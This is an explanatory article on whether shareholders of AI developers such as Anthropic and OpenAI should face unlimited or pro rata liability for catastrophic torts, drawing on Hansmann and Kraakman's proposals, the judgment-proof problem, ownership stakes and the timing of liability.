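# Unlimited Shareholder Liability and Veil Piercing Against Investors in AI Developers

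## Limited liability and the investors behind AI developers

Limited liability is the rule that shareholders are not personally liable for their company's debts and can lose only what they invested. Someone who puts $1,000 into a company that later fails owing billions loses only the $1,000. Almost every business corporation operates under this rule, including the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Lawyers and economists have proposed several ways around it. Under unlimited shareholder liability, shareholders would owe whatever the company could not pay. Veil piercing is narrower. In exceptional cases, a court makes shareholders pay a company's debts because they dominated the company and abused its separate legal form.

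For decades, the debate over shareholder liability mainly concerned oil spills, toxic chemicals and dangerous products. It now also covers AI developers. A developer whose system caused a catastrophe could owe far more than it owns, while its shareholders include several of the richest companies in the world. Whether the law should hold those shareholders liable, and whether doing so would make a catastrophe less likely, depends on what limited liability does and who the shareholders are.

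### Lenders and tort claimants

A bank that lends to a company knows it cannot collect from the shareholders. It can charge a higher rate, take collateral, forbid the company to pay out its cash as dividends, or refuse the loan. If the bank estimates a 2% chance of losing the whole loan within a year, about two extra percentage points of interest cover the expected loss. The shareholders therefore pay for limited liability through higher interest, and a lender who accepted that rate has little ground for complaint when the company fails.

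A tort claimant is someone the company has wrongfully harmed. Unlike a bank that lends to the company, the claimant never agreed to bear the risk that it cannot pay, and receives no interest for bearing it. Suppose an AI system disables a power grid and hospital patients die. Once the company has exhausted its assets and insurance, the patients' families, or any government that helps them, bear the unpaid part of the judgment (the excess damages).

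Bankruptcy law in the United States makes tort claimants' position worse. The law professors Hansmann and Kraakman pointed out in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991) that these claimants are paid after secured creditors and share what remains with the company's general creditors. For a given amount of capital, a company that borrows more leaves less for the people it injures. No general law requires a company to hold a minimum amount of capital or to buy liability insurance. The bankruptcy scholar LoPucki wrote in *Against Limited Liability* (April 2026) that "for entity owners, tort liability is optional." This is a fair description of the legal minimum, but it is too strong for a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in the bank, whose owners have a great deal to lose.

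Hansmann and Kraakman would keep limited liability for creditors who bargain and drop it for tort claimants. They admit that the two groups are hard to separate. A business that pays for access to an AI model, for example, has a contract with the developer, but it has probably never thought about the developer's solvency.

### The standard defence of the rule

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel set out the best-known economic defence of limited liability in 1985, in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*. The main alternative they considered was joint and several liability, under which claimants can collect the whole sum from any one shareholder, who must then seek contribution from the others.

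Under joint and several unlimited liability, a person with $10,000 of shares in a failed developer would have to consider how wealthy the other shareholders were. If Amazon were among them, claimants would probably pursue Amazon rather than her. If Amazon had sold its shares to an empty shell company the week before, they might seek to take her house. Every shareholder would therefore need to monitor who owned the other shares. Limited liability removes that need because no shareholder's loss depends on another's wealth.

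Limited liability also makes shares easy to trade. Shareholders can lose only what they paid for a share, so it is worth the same to a billionaire as to a student. This allows it to have a single market price that reflects the company's prospects. Under joint and several liability, the share would be worth less to the billionaire than to the student, because claimants could take more from the billionaire.

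The third benefit of limited liability is that it makes diversification safer. An investor who spreads her savings evenly over a hundred companies lowers her risk, because the failure of one costs her at most a hundredth of her money. Under unlimited liability, any one of them could cost her everything she owned. Each new holding would add a chance of ruin, so she would do better to hold a few companies and supervise them closely. Large companies that raise money from millions of passive savers would then struggle to exist.

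LoPucki accepts the points about monitoring and diversification and rejects most of the rest. Easterbrook and Fischel argued that limited liability attracts capital. LoPucki replies that it does so only to the extent that the companies receiving the capital push their accident costs onto other people. This reply is somewhat incomplete, because limited liability also spares investors lawsuits, legal uncertainty and the trouble of keeping reserves, which they would otherwise face even if the company harmed nobody. His historical argument, that stock markets functioned before limited liability became universal, is stronger.

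It is therefore unclear how much of Easterbrook and Fischel's 1985 defence of limited liability holds for tort claims. According to Hansmann and Kraakman, Easterbrook and Fischel were mainly concerned with creditors who had contracts. The two arguments that LoPucki finds persuasive apply to joint and several liability, and are much weaker against a rule that charges each shareholder only in proportion to her stake.

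### The judgment-proof problem

Despite these benefits, limited liability has a drawback for safety. A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. In his 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell explained that such a company has no financial reason to avoid the part of the harm that it will never pay for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes this effect as a cap on the company's downside risk, which leads the company to take less care than it should.

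Suppose a developer has $200bn available to pay claims, and its owners have nothing else at stake. It runs a 1% risk of an accident that would do $1tn of harm, and a $3bn precaution would cut that risk to 0.4%. Suppose also that the developer is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about average outcomes, and that a court would hold it liable for all the harm.

| | Chance of accident | Expected harm to society | Expected payment by the developer |
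|---|---|---|---|
| Without the precaution | 1% | $10bn | $2bn |
| With the precaution | 0.4% | $4bn | $0.8bn |
| Saving | 0.6 points | $6bn | $1.2bn |

Society would gain $6bn from the $3bn precaution, but the developer would save only $1.2bn, so it skips the precaution. The developer's saving equals the reduction in probability multiplied by the harm or by its own assets, whichever is smaller. Once the harm exceeds $200bn, its size no longer affects the decision, and the developer would make the same choice if the accident threatened $10tn. The developer would need at least $500bn at stake for the precaution to be worth buying, because 0.6% of $500bn is $3bn. Investor liability would in effect supply the missing $300bn from the shareholders' own assets.

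Limited liability also affects whether a developer takes on a dangerous project at all. Suppose a new model would bring $5bn of benefits, all captured by the developer, and would carry the same 1% risk with no precaution available. The expected harm is $10bn, so the project has an expected net cost to society of $5bn. But the developer expects to pay only $2bn in damages and so to gain $3bn. Hansmann and Kraakman used this reasoning to conclude that limited liability leads to too much investment in hazardous industries, as well as too little spending on precautions. Their worked example assumes that the sole shareholder is a parent company with enough assets to cover any judgment. If the shareholder could also go bankrupt, unlimited liability would only raise the cap on damages, not remove it.

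There is some evidence that companies respond to the cap. Hansmann and Kraakman cite a 1990 study in which Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found that, between 1967 and 1980, small firms formed at a noticeably higher rate in relatively hazardous industries than in others. Ringleb and Wiggins attributed this to an effort to avoid liability. They did not report how many of the new firms were subsidiaries of larger ones, so the study cannot show whether large companies were using small ones to shield themselves or independent businesses were entering these industries.

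Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best documented developer to compare with the $200bn figure, because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of its October filing, reports that it had $131bn on hand. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that it expected to keep about $117bn from the share sale, which would bring the total to nearly $250bn. But Anthropic will not hold this money in reserve for claimants. It has signed commitments of roughly $900bn, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, of which $70.7bn falls due within a year. In a bankruptcy, suppliers with unpaid bills would compete with injured people for whatever was left.

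The example also fits less well because investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5tn when it listed, mostly for profits it has yet to earn. Claimants could not easily collect those future profits, but shareholders would lose them if an accident destroyed the company. With $1.5tn at stake, the $3bn precaution would reduce the owners' expected loss by $9bn, so they would buy it. For the most valuable developers, the judgment-proof problem therefore begins at a higher level of harm than their bank balances suggest. If there were a 1% risk of $10tn in harm, cutting the probability by the same 0.6 percentage points would be worth $60bn to society but only $9bn to shareholders, who would reject any precaution costing between those amounts. For smaller developers, the problem begins at much lower levels of harm.

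Customers also put some pressure on developers to be safe, since people stop buying products that hurt them. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, argues that this pressure is much weaker for accidents that harm people who don't use the product, which include most catastrophes.

### Who owns the developers

Three of the largest AI developers are part of bigger companies and have no outside shareholders of their own. Alphabet, Google's parent, owns all of Google DeepMind. Meta builds its models in-house. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. SpaceX filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in May and went public in June. Musk has 84% of SpaceX's votes, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and as of late November directors were negotiating a merger with Tesla that could leave him with about 74% of the votes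 in the combined company. Founders also hold shares with extra votes at Alphabet and Meta.

For units like these, liability depends more on legal form than on who the shareholders are. If the parent company itself builds and sells the model, the parent is the wrongdoer and claimants can reach all its assets. If a subsidiary does the work, the parent is only a shareholder, and limited liability protects it as it would a small investor. LoPucki contends that, for this reason, even the largest businesses increasingly put their dangerous operations into thinly funded subsidiaries.

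OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a more complicated set of owners. After the company reorganised in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the operating company, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation also holds a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) valued the Foundation's shares and warrant together at about $167 billion at the end of 2025.

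Those percentages have since shrunk. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110bn of new investment in February: $50bn from Amazon, $30bn from the chipmaker Nvidia and $30bn from the Japanese investment group SoftBank, at a valuation of $730bn before the new money. If Microsoft and the Foundation bought nothing further, that round alone cut their stakes to about 23.5% and 22.6%. OpenAI then reportedly raised another $11bn at a valuation of $1.25tn, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (November 2026). The company remains private. It submitted a confidential draft for a share listing in June, according to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026), but its chief executive, Sam Altman, later ruled out going public in 2026.

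SoftBank is the clearest example of a large financial investor, one interested mainly in the value of its shares. It expected its total investment in OpenAI to reach $64.6bn, for about 13% of the company, according to SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). Claimants' ability to collect from SoftBank could depend on how it holds and finances that stake. It makes the new investment through a fund, Vision Fund 2, and it borrowed the whole $10bn that it paid in July, according to SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026), so it does not necessarily have another $10bn available to pay claims.

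Anthropic's largest outside shareholders also sell it computing power. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports, from the final prospectus, that Amazon owned 14.6% and Google 13.4% when trading began on 19 November. Amazon had invested about $18bn and Google about $33bn, and their stakes were worth some $161bn and $147bn at the offer price. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its share to 23.6% if it could convert them all. Google's $33bn includes $10bn of a $26bn private sale that accompanied the public offering. The other buyers in that sale were Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. The public offering raised about $81bn, so its buyers acquired a little over 5% of the company.

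Amazon, Google and Microsoft are strategic investors, meaning investors that also have a business relationship with the developer. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3bn with Google by 2033 and $110bn with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, and sales through cloud companies' marketplaces made up about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10bn of revenue in a single quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's total. These investors also have contractual rights that ordinary shareholders lack. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google owns a large part of a company that competes with its own laboratory. A rule that reached strategic investors would therefore fall repeatedly on the same few companies, though these have very large balance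 sheets.

These companies mostly lack voting power. All of Amazon's and Google's Anthropic stock is Class N, which carries the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no vote on general matters. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two other classes that carry power but no claim on profits. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the general vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, holds the Class T stock, which lets it elect a majority of the board, currently four of seven directors. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. At OpenAI, the Foundation appoints every director of the operating company and can replace them at any time, although it owns only about a quarter of the shares.

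Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, speculates that the technology companies stop short of control only because control would alarm regulators. Whatever their motive, the companies with the most money to pay a judgment largely do not choose the directors at Anthropic and OpenAI. At SpaceX, by contrast, Musk has both the votes and a fortune.

### Routes to an investor

The legal theory determines which of these owners a claimant could reach. If a legislature made every shareholder owe a proportional share of the excess damages, Amazon would owe 14.6% of Anthropic's, whether or not its shares carried votes. If the legislature instead imposed unlimited liability on whoever controls the company, Amazon might owe nothing, and claimants would look to the founders, the OpenAI Foundation and Musk.

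A court could also disregard a company's separate legal identity without any new statute, either by piercing the veil or by treating a group of companies as one business. That theory suits a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary far better than a minority shareholder with no vote. A claimant could instead sue the investor for its own wrongful acts, for example if a cloud company kept running a system it knew was dangerous. The claimant would have to prove what the company knew and did, and whether the company owned shares would not matter.

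## Making every shareholder pay in proportion to their stake

The leading proposal for charging all of a company's shareholders comes from Hansmann and Kraakman's 1991 article. When a tort judgment exceeds what the company can pay, each shareholder would owe a share of the excess damages equal to their share of the equity. This is pro rata shareholder liability. A shareholder who owns a fraction *s* of the company would owe:

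*s* × max(0, damages − company assets and insurance)

The "max" means that shareholders owe nothing extra while the company can pay, so they lose money only through a lower share price, as they do today.

The developer in the earlier example had $200bn and caused $1tn of harm, so the excess damages are $800bn. An investor with 25% of the shares would owe $200bn, and one with 0.001% would owe $8m. Both would also lose their shares. If everyone paid, the owners would together bear the full $1tn. The $3bn precaution that the developer rejected under limited liability would then save them $6bn on average, so they would want the developer to buy it.

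Where one company owns all of another, *s* is 1 and the parent owes everything the subsidiary cannot pay. If the parent cannot pay, its own shareholders owe what remains. *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1992) illustrates this with an invented chemical company, Union Carbicide. A gas leak at a plant run by a subsidiary with $20m of net assets causes $10bn of damage. The victims take the subsidiary's $20m, then the parent's $5bn, and the parent's shareholders owe the remaining $4.98bn. An investor with $50,000 of the parent's stock, in a portfolio of $100m, loses that stock and pays almost $50,000 more. Under limited liability, the victims might collect only the $20m. Under unlimited liability, claimants who had exhausted the assets of a Google DeepMind subsidiary could likewise turn to Alphabet and then to Alphabet's shareholders.

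The formula sets each shareholder's liability by equity, regardless of voting power. If the developer in the example had Anthropic's shareholders, Amazon would owe about $117bn, while the co-founders would owe nothing extra for their controlling Class F share. Mendelson (2002), in *A Control-Based Approach to Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, objected that proportional liability treats all shareholders alike. Someone who controls a company can often take more than a proportional share of its benefits, so a proportional share of the damages may not be enough to deter them.

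Securities that can convert into shares make the size of an investor's stake uncertain. If Amazon converted all its Anthropic notes, its bill in the example would rise to about $189bn. Hansmann and Kraakman (1992) suggested in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?*, their second reply to critics, that courts should count convertible securities as shares, at the stated conversion rate, when a company appears to have used them to avoid liability. Amazon would presumably answer that it had ordinary commercial reasons for holding notes.

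Hansmann and Kraakman wanted the rule to cover every corporation, because if it applied only to companies with a few owners, those companies could escape it by selling some shares to the public. They did not expect public shareholders to pay often, and thought parent companies and the owners of closely held firms would pay most of the claims. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, does not cover investors who merely own shares. It would make AI developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, meaning liable even if they had taken reasonable care, and it also covers affiliates that manage the development or release of models.

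### The contrast with joint and several liability

Hansmann and Kraakman used the example of a hotel company to compare their pro rata rule with joint and several liability. A wealthy investor owns 5% of the company, and two hoteliers with almost no money own the other 95%. A fire causes damages that exceed the company's assets by $200m. Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect all $200m from the wealthy investor, whose right to recover the hoteliers' share from them is worth nothing. Under pro rata liability, she owes $10m. The victims can pursue the hoteliers for the other $190m, but the hoteliers don't have the money to pay it.

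Joint and several liability therefore has a real advantage, because under it the wealthy investor would refuse to put money into the hotel unless it carried enough insurance or she had checked the fire exits. Pro rata liability gives her much less reason to insist on either. It even allows rich and poor investors to profit together from a project that does more harm than good. Suppose the rich partner supplies 40% of the capital and takes 50% of the shares. The extra 10% compensates her for the half of the excess damages she would have to pay, and gives her part of the gain from leaving the other half unpaid. Under joint and several liability she would owe both halves, and the deal would not be worth making.

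If every shareholder can pay, proportional liability and joint and several liability produce the same final result. The main difference is whether the victims must collect from each shareholder or the richest shareholder must collect from the others. Carney (1998) reports in *Limited Liability*, a literature survey, that the law professor David Leebron thought joint and several liability would also make shareholders supervise their companies more closely.

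Hansmann and Kraakman chose pro rata liability over joint and several liability because joint and several liability is unworkable for companies with publicly traded shares, and because they wanted one rule for all companies. They admit that they would find it hard to choose between the two if all companies had only a handful of owners. In the AI example, joint and several liability could make a shareholder with a 0.001% stake liable for the whole $800bn.

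### What is left of the case for limited liability

Pro rata liability removes most of the problems that Easterbrook and Fischel identified. A small investor no longer needs to worry that Amazon might sell its shares to an empty shell company, because her own liability would stay the same. She still has a reason to watch the developer's safety record, as the rule intends.

Shares could also keep a single market price, because the liability formula does not depend on the holder's wealth. A billionaire and a student with one share each would face the same bill. Hansmann and Kraakman note a small exception for people whom the bill would bankrupt. A share is worth slightly more to them because they would not pay the full bill. *Limited liability and shares’ pricing* reaches a similar conclusion using the capital asset pricing model, a standard method of valuing shares by their contribution to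 the risk of a diversified portfolio. It finds that pro rata liability preserves the benefits of limited liability for pricing and trading, and suggests that any remaining advantage of limited liability probably lies in simpler bankruptcy procedures.

Diversification would still reduce risk, because a shareholder with a small stake would owe only a small share of the damages. Investors would need to hold more companies to be as safe as they are under limited liability, and those without enough money to do so could use mutual funds.

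Hansmann and Kraakman reject the common objection that charging the shareholders of a large company cannot make it safer because they do not run it. Suppose a company has $2bn and causes $3bn of harm. If lack of control excuses the shareholders from the last $1bn, it should also excuse them from the first $2bn, which they lose when their shares become worthless. On that reasoning, public companies should have no tort liability at all. This is a good answer to the claim that shareholder liability is unfair in principle, but it does not show that liability would change what managers do. For that, Hansmann and Kraakman rely on share prices. Investors would pay less for a company with large expected damages, and managers generally want a high share price. Even if managers ignored the price, risky companies would find it harder to raise money, and fewer of them would exist.

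Carney finds a tension in this argument. Hansmann and Kraakman also believe that managers give little weight to disasters that may come to light only after they have left. If so, it is unclear why the stock market would price those losses accurately. The tension is greatest for slow harms such as asbestos disease. It would be weaker for an AI system that caused a disaster within a year or two of release, because managers would have less time to leave before the disaster.

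Proportional liability would still make a large stake in a risky company less attractive than many small stakes in different companies. That could weaken supervision of managers, because a large shareholder is often the only one with enough at stake to supervise them. Hansmann and Kraakman acknowledge this drawback but expect it to be small. It could be larger for AI developers, which depend on a few very large investors. Had Google faced a possible bill of more than $100bn for its stake in Anthropic, it might have invested less, demanded votes and safety audits, or sold computing power without buying shares.

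Another argument for limited liability is that it restrains courts that award excessive damages. Hansmann and Kraakman consider it a poor restraint because it protects a thinly funded polluter as much as a careful company facing an unreasonable verdict. They would rather have judges adjust damages directly, for example by awarding less against individual owners who have most of their money in one business.

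Carney also cites Alan Schwartz's argument that liability cannot deter harms nobody could have foreseen. That argument has some force for novel technologies, but less for dangers that developers have already described publicly.

Hansmann and Kraakman thought evasion and enforcement across borders were more serious problems. Joseph Grundfest argued in 1992 that risky shares would end up with investors whom courts could not reach, and Janet Cooper Alexander argued that individual states lacked the power to enforce the rule against shareholders elsewhere. In their replies, Hansmann and Kraakman were confident that the rule was feasible but unsure that it was worth adopting: "Maybe such a regime would not be worth the candle. Maybe it would."

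### Which day's shareholders pay

Shares in a public company change hands every day, so the law must specify whose shares count. Hansmann and Kraakman considered several dates.

Under an occurrence rule, those who held shares when the tort occurred would pay. This rule would be the hardest to evade, because shareholders cannot sell before an accident they do not expect. But many torts have no clear date. Asbestos, for example, injured people over ten or twenty years, and a court would have to divide the damages among everyone who owned shares during that time. Anyone who had ever held a share would also remain at risk indefinitely from wrongdoing that nobody had yet discovered.

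A judgment rule, which charges whoever holds shares when the court rules against the company, is the easiest to administer. It is also the easiest to evade, because lawsuits take years and shareholders could use that time to sell or give their shares to people with no money.

Under a claims-made rule, whoever owns shares when a victim files a claim is liable for it. Shareholders can then shed undiscovered liabilities by selling, and those who still hold shares when a claim arrives get clear notice. But shareholders could also sell in the days between a disaster and the first lawsuit. If claims build up gradually, the first few could set off a rush to sell before the rest arrive.

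Hansmann and Kraakman therefore proposed an "information-based" rule. Liability would attach to those who hold shares at the earliest of these moments:

- when victims file the claims;
- when managers first learn that such claims are highly likely;
- when the company dissolves without a successor that has agreed to take on its debts.

Managers could set the liability date themselves by announcing that certain conduct was likely to produce claims exceeding the company's net value, and accepting responsibility on behalf of everyone who then held shares. They would have good reasons to act quickly. Hardly anyone would want to buy the shares until the date was settled, and delay would not help existing shareholders if a court later chose the earlier date anyway. Securities law and managers' duties to shareholders would also encourage disclosure. If managers failed to act or chose too late a date,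 victims could ask a court to set one, and Hansmann and Kraakman would have the court choose the earliest plausible date. Once the date was set, later buyers would be free of that liability and normal trading could resume.

AI makes the choice of date harder, because years can pass between the decisions that make a model dangerous and the harm it causes. Suppose a developer trains a model in 2027 and releases it in March 2028. In June 2029, attackers use it to shut down a power grid. Victims file their first claims that September, and the court gives judgment in 2033. A pension fund owns shares in the developer during training and sells them to a hedge fund just before the release. The hedge fund sells them to a bank a week after the attack, and the bank keeps them until 2031.

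| Rule | Who pays for these shares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The hedge fund if the tort occurred at the release or the attack; the pension fund if it occurred during training | The court must decide when the tort occurred |
| Judgment | Whoever owns the shares in 2033 | Shareholders have four years to pass them on |
| Claims-made | The bank | Shareholders can sell between June and September 2029 |
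| Information-based | The hedge fund, because managers would expect claims as soon as the attack happened | The court must decide what managers knew and when |

The occurrence rule works badly here. A court would probably look first to the date of the attack, but the Future of Life Institute's bill declares the development, training and release of a frontier model to be the dangerous activity. Under a law like that, lawyers could argue for any date from 2027 to 2029.

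The information-based rule is more sensible because the hedge fund cannot escape by selling after the attack. But the pension fund pays nothing, even though it owned shares when the developer decided how to train and test the model. Hansmann and Kraakman would answer that the pension fund pays by receiving less for its shares. If buyers in March 2028 saw a 1% chance of an $800bn bill, they would pay about $8bn less for the whole company.

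That answer depends on what buyers know. Suppose the developer's tests in February 2028 had shown that the model could help attackers shut down power grids, and the developer had kept the results secret. The pension fund would then sell at the full price. The information-based rule would not make the fund liable, because managers who know of a 1% risk do not know that claims are highly likely. Hansmann and Kraakman suggested requiring managers to disclose likely excess damages as soon as they learn of them. For AI, that disclosure would come too late to affect the decision to release, so developers would also have to publish evidence of dangerous capabilities before any harm occurred.

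Downloadable models create another difficulty. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make a developer liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm from such a model for five years after release, and would give victims six years from discovering an injury to sue. Suppose another group used the same model for a second attack in 2031. If the 2029 announcement had covered all claims arising from the release, the shareholders of 2029 would owe the excess damages for both attacks, even if they had sold their shares before the second. This seems reasonable when nobody can recall the copies, but less so for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, because the shareholders of 2030 would profit from keeping it available while those of 2029 bore the extra risk.

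Hansmann and Kraakman anticipated that new shareholders might strip the company of assets or block a settlement, since the old shareholders would pay most of the cost. They proposed legally requiring managers to protect the old shareholders, perhaps by buying them insurance or appointing a separate committee to negotiate with victims. A court could also treat the decision to keep a dangerous model running as new conduct with its own liability date.

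### Collecting from shareholders

LoPucki warns that enforcing pro rata liability against a large company might take hundreds of thousands of lawsuits. Hansmann and Kraakman designed their procedure to need only one main case. The victims would sue the company, which would defend itself on behalf of all its shareholders. If the company lost and went bankrupt, the bankruptcy court would use up its assets and insurance, then bill each shareholder for their part of the remainder. Shareholders could not relitigate whether the company was at fault. According to Hansmann and Kraakman's reply to Alexander, shareholders could normally dispute only whether they had owned the shares on the liability date, though in some cases they could also argue that the company had not represented them properly.

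Bankruptcy trustees already collect unpaid bills from thousands of a failed company's customers. To discourage shareholders from ignoring the bill or fighting it without good reason, the court would add its collection costs to what they owed. Hansmann and Kraakman preferred a federal law that would bring all the claims from a disaster into one court. They would also have the rule take effect at least two years after its adoption, to give investors time to diversify or buy insurance.

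Collecting damages from shareholders would be easier at the largest AI developers because their ownership is concentrated. If the developer in the example had Anthropic's shareholders, claims against Amazon and Google alone would cover 28% of the excess damages, or $224bn. At OpenAI, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation and SoftBank would owe more than half. They might not all be able to pay, since the Foundation's stake in OpenAI could be worth very little after the accident and SoftBank borrowed to buy part of its stake.

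When people own shares through a fund, Hansmann and Kraakman would bill the fund first and turn to its investors only if it could not pay. A diversified mutual fund could nearly always pay, so its investors would rarely be billed. The provision for billing investors is aimed at thinly funded holding companies, and could matter for an investor that holds its stake in a developer through a separate fund, as SoftBank does. Diversified pension funds would pay from their own assets without billing their members.

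Insurance could reduce the number of bills further, because the trustee could collect from a few insurance companies instead of thousands of individuals. Hansmann and Kraakman expected insurers or brokers to sell small shareholders standard policies that covered their whole portfolio and had no upper limit. Unlimited cover was unusual, but British drivers at the time had to carry it for personal injuries. After a disaster, shareholders could also buy retroactive insurance, which covers an event that has already happened but whose final cost is uncertain. The best-known example followed a fire at an MGM hotel.

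These policies would be harder to provide for investors in AI developers. If small investors held 5% of the developer in the example, their combined bill would be $40bn, and all their policies would pay out at once. In 1990, by comparison, the most liability cover a company could buy outside specialist markets was $400m to $500m.

Pro rata liability would also affect settlements. A company with $3bn that causes $10bn of harm may persuade victims to accept $2.5bn, because they could never collect more than $3bn and might get nothing at trial. If they could also collect from shareholders, they would demand more. Pro rata liability could therefore make dangerous conduct more expensive even when no shareholder paid anything.

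### Why lenders and suppliers would still have limited claims

The proposal leaves limited liability in place for contract debts, since lenders can charge for the risk or ask the owners to guarantee the loan. Limited liability also saves lenders work, because a bank that lends to one subsidiary can study that business without valuing everything else the parent owns.

Product injuries fall between contract and tort, since the victim may have bought the product. Hansmann and Kraakman would ask whether people in the victim's position could have assessed the risk beforehand and refused to deal with the company. If so, the claim is contractual and the shareholders owe nothing beyond their investment. Courts would apply this test to types of victims rather than to each person. A data-centre operator owed rent clearly has a contractual claim, and a patient who dies when a hospital loses power clearly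 has a tort claim. A hospital that paid to use the model is harder to classify, because it probably could not have judged the chance of a catastrophic failure.

Hansmann and Kraakman would also change the order in which creditors are paid in bankruptcy. Tort claimants, who now share with unsecured lenders and suppliers, would be paid after all creditors with contracts, unless the parties had agreed otherwise. Lenders would then no longer need to estimate the risk of a disaster. Hansmann and Kraakman think tort claimants would benefit too, because they could collect from the shareholders.

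Whether tort claimants would benefit depends on the collectible fraction, the share of excess damages they could recover from shareholders. Suppose the developer has $200bn, and owes $200bn to unsecured suppliers and lenders and $1tn to victims. Under present law, all three groups would share the money in proportion to their claims, and the victims would receive about $167bn. Under the proposal, the suppliers and lenders would take all $200bn, and the excess damages would rise to the full $1tn. The victims would be better off only if they could collect more than about 17% of that $1tn from shareholders.

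Strategic investors would be creditors as well as shareholders. If Anthropic went bankrupt after a disaster, Google and Amazon could each claim payment under their computing contracts ahead of the victims, while owing those victims money as shareholders.

### How large the bills could be

Hansmann and Kraakman thought even a catastrophic judgment would seldom exceed a public company's value by more than "a multiple of five". On that assumption, an investor with $5,000 of her $100,000 portfolio in the company would lose $25,000, a quarter of the portfolio. A large institution with 0.2% of its assets in the company would lose 1%. They compared losses of this size to ordinary movements in the stock market.

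The figure was a guess, but it was consistent with the worst example available. The asbestos producer Johns-Manville put $1.7bn, most of its value, into a trust for its victims. The trust ran out after settling about 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims, and the remaining claims were worth an estimated $6bn. Total claims were therefore around four and a half times what the trust had received.

The stylised AI accident is also at the limit of the guess, since the $1tn harm is five times the developer's $200bn value. But the bill depends heavily on the size of the harm and the value of the developer. The table shows what the investor with $5,000 of shares would lose, assuming the shares become worthless.

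| Value of the developer | Available to claimants | Harm | Her bill | Her total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200bn | $200bn | $1tn | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| $200bn | $200bn | $10tn | $245,000 | $250,000 |
| $1.5tn | $200bn | $1tn | about $2,700 | about $7,700 |
| $1.5tn | $200bn | $10tn | about $32,700 | about $37,700 |
| $10bn | $10bn | $1tn | $495,000 | $500,000 |

The guess holds up reasonably well for a developer as valuable as Anthropic was at its listing. Even $10tn of harm would be less than seven times its market value, and the investor would keep more than half of her savings. The guess fails badly for a small developer. A company worth $10bn could release a model that did $1tn of harm, and a modest investment in it would then bankrupt her. Unlike a chemical company, whose plants and products usually limit the damage it can do, a software company can distribute a dangerous product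 around the world without first becoming large.

Most of the events that AI legislation describes as catastrophic would fall far below these amounts. The threshold in the Future of Life Institute's bill is 100 deaths or $1bn of property damage, which a developer with $200bn could pay for without money from its shareholders. The guess is least reliable for the rare, extreme AI accidents that worry people most. A 2025 proposal on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs is meant for damages too large for any one developer to pay, and would make the other frontier developers jointly liable for the rest.

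Hansmann and Kraakman also assume in their arithmetic that investors are diversified. At Anthropic's listing value, a 0.001% stake was worth $15m. An early employee with that stake and little else would lose the $15m and then owe another $8m. Hansmann and Kraakman thought courts might reduce damages where owners had concentrated holdings, but a court could hardly set one level of damages for the employee and another for Amazon without abandoning the proportional formula.

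Diversification protects shareholders less if the disaster damages the whole economy. An accident that did $10tn of harm would probably reduce the value of most other shares just when shareholders had to pay. Investors in Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia would lose more through those companies' own stakes in AI developers. An index fund with only a small direct holding in the developer might still get far less than it had expected for its other shares.

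## Whether investors could evade proportional liability

Pro rata liability works only if courts can find the shareholders and the shareholders can pay. Grundfest (1992), in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability*, argued that the stock market would defeat it. As Hansmann and Kraakman summarise his argument, it has four steps:

1. Courts cannot collect from some investors, because they have few assets or live where US judgments have no force.
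2. Shares in a risky company are worth more to these investors than to anyone else, since they receive the same profits without the possible bill. They therefore buy most of the shares.
3. Investors who would have to pay keep to safer companies.
4. The two groups trade options and similar contracts until each has roughly the mix of risk and return it would have had under limited liability.

The risky company then raises money almost as cheaply as before, and its victims still go unpaid.

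The second step depends on how large the possible liability is relative to the company's value. In the earlier example, a developer worth $200bn had a 1% chance of leaving $800bn unpaid. Investors who would have to pay would value the whole company at $8bn less, so an investor beyond the courts' reach could outbid them by about 4%. For a developer worth $1.5tn, with the same $200bn available to claimants, the difference would be only about 0.5%. For a developer worth $10bn with a 1% chance of doing $1tn of harm, it would be $9.9bn, almost the company's entire value. Investors therefore have the strongest incentive to evade liability at small developers, which are also the least able to pay for the harm they do.

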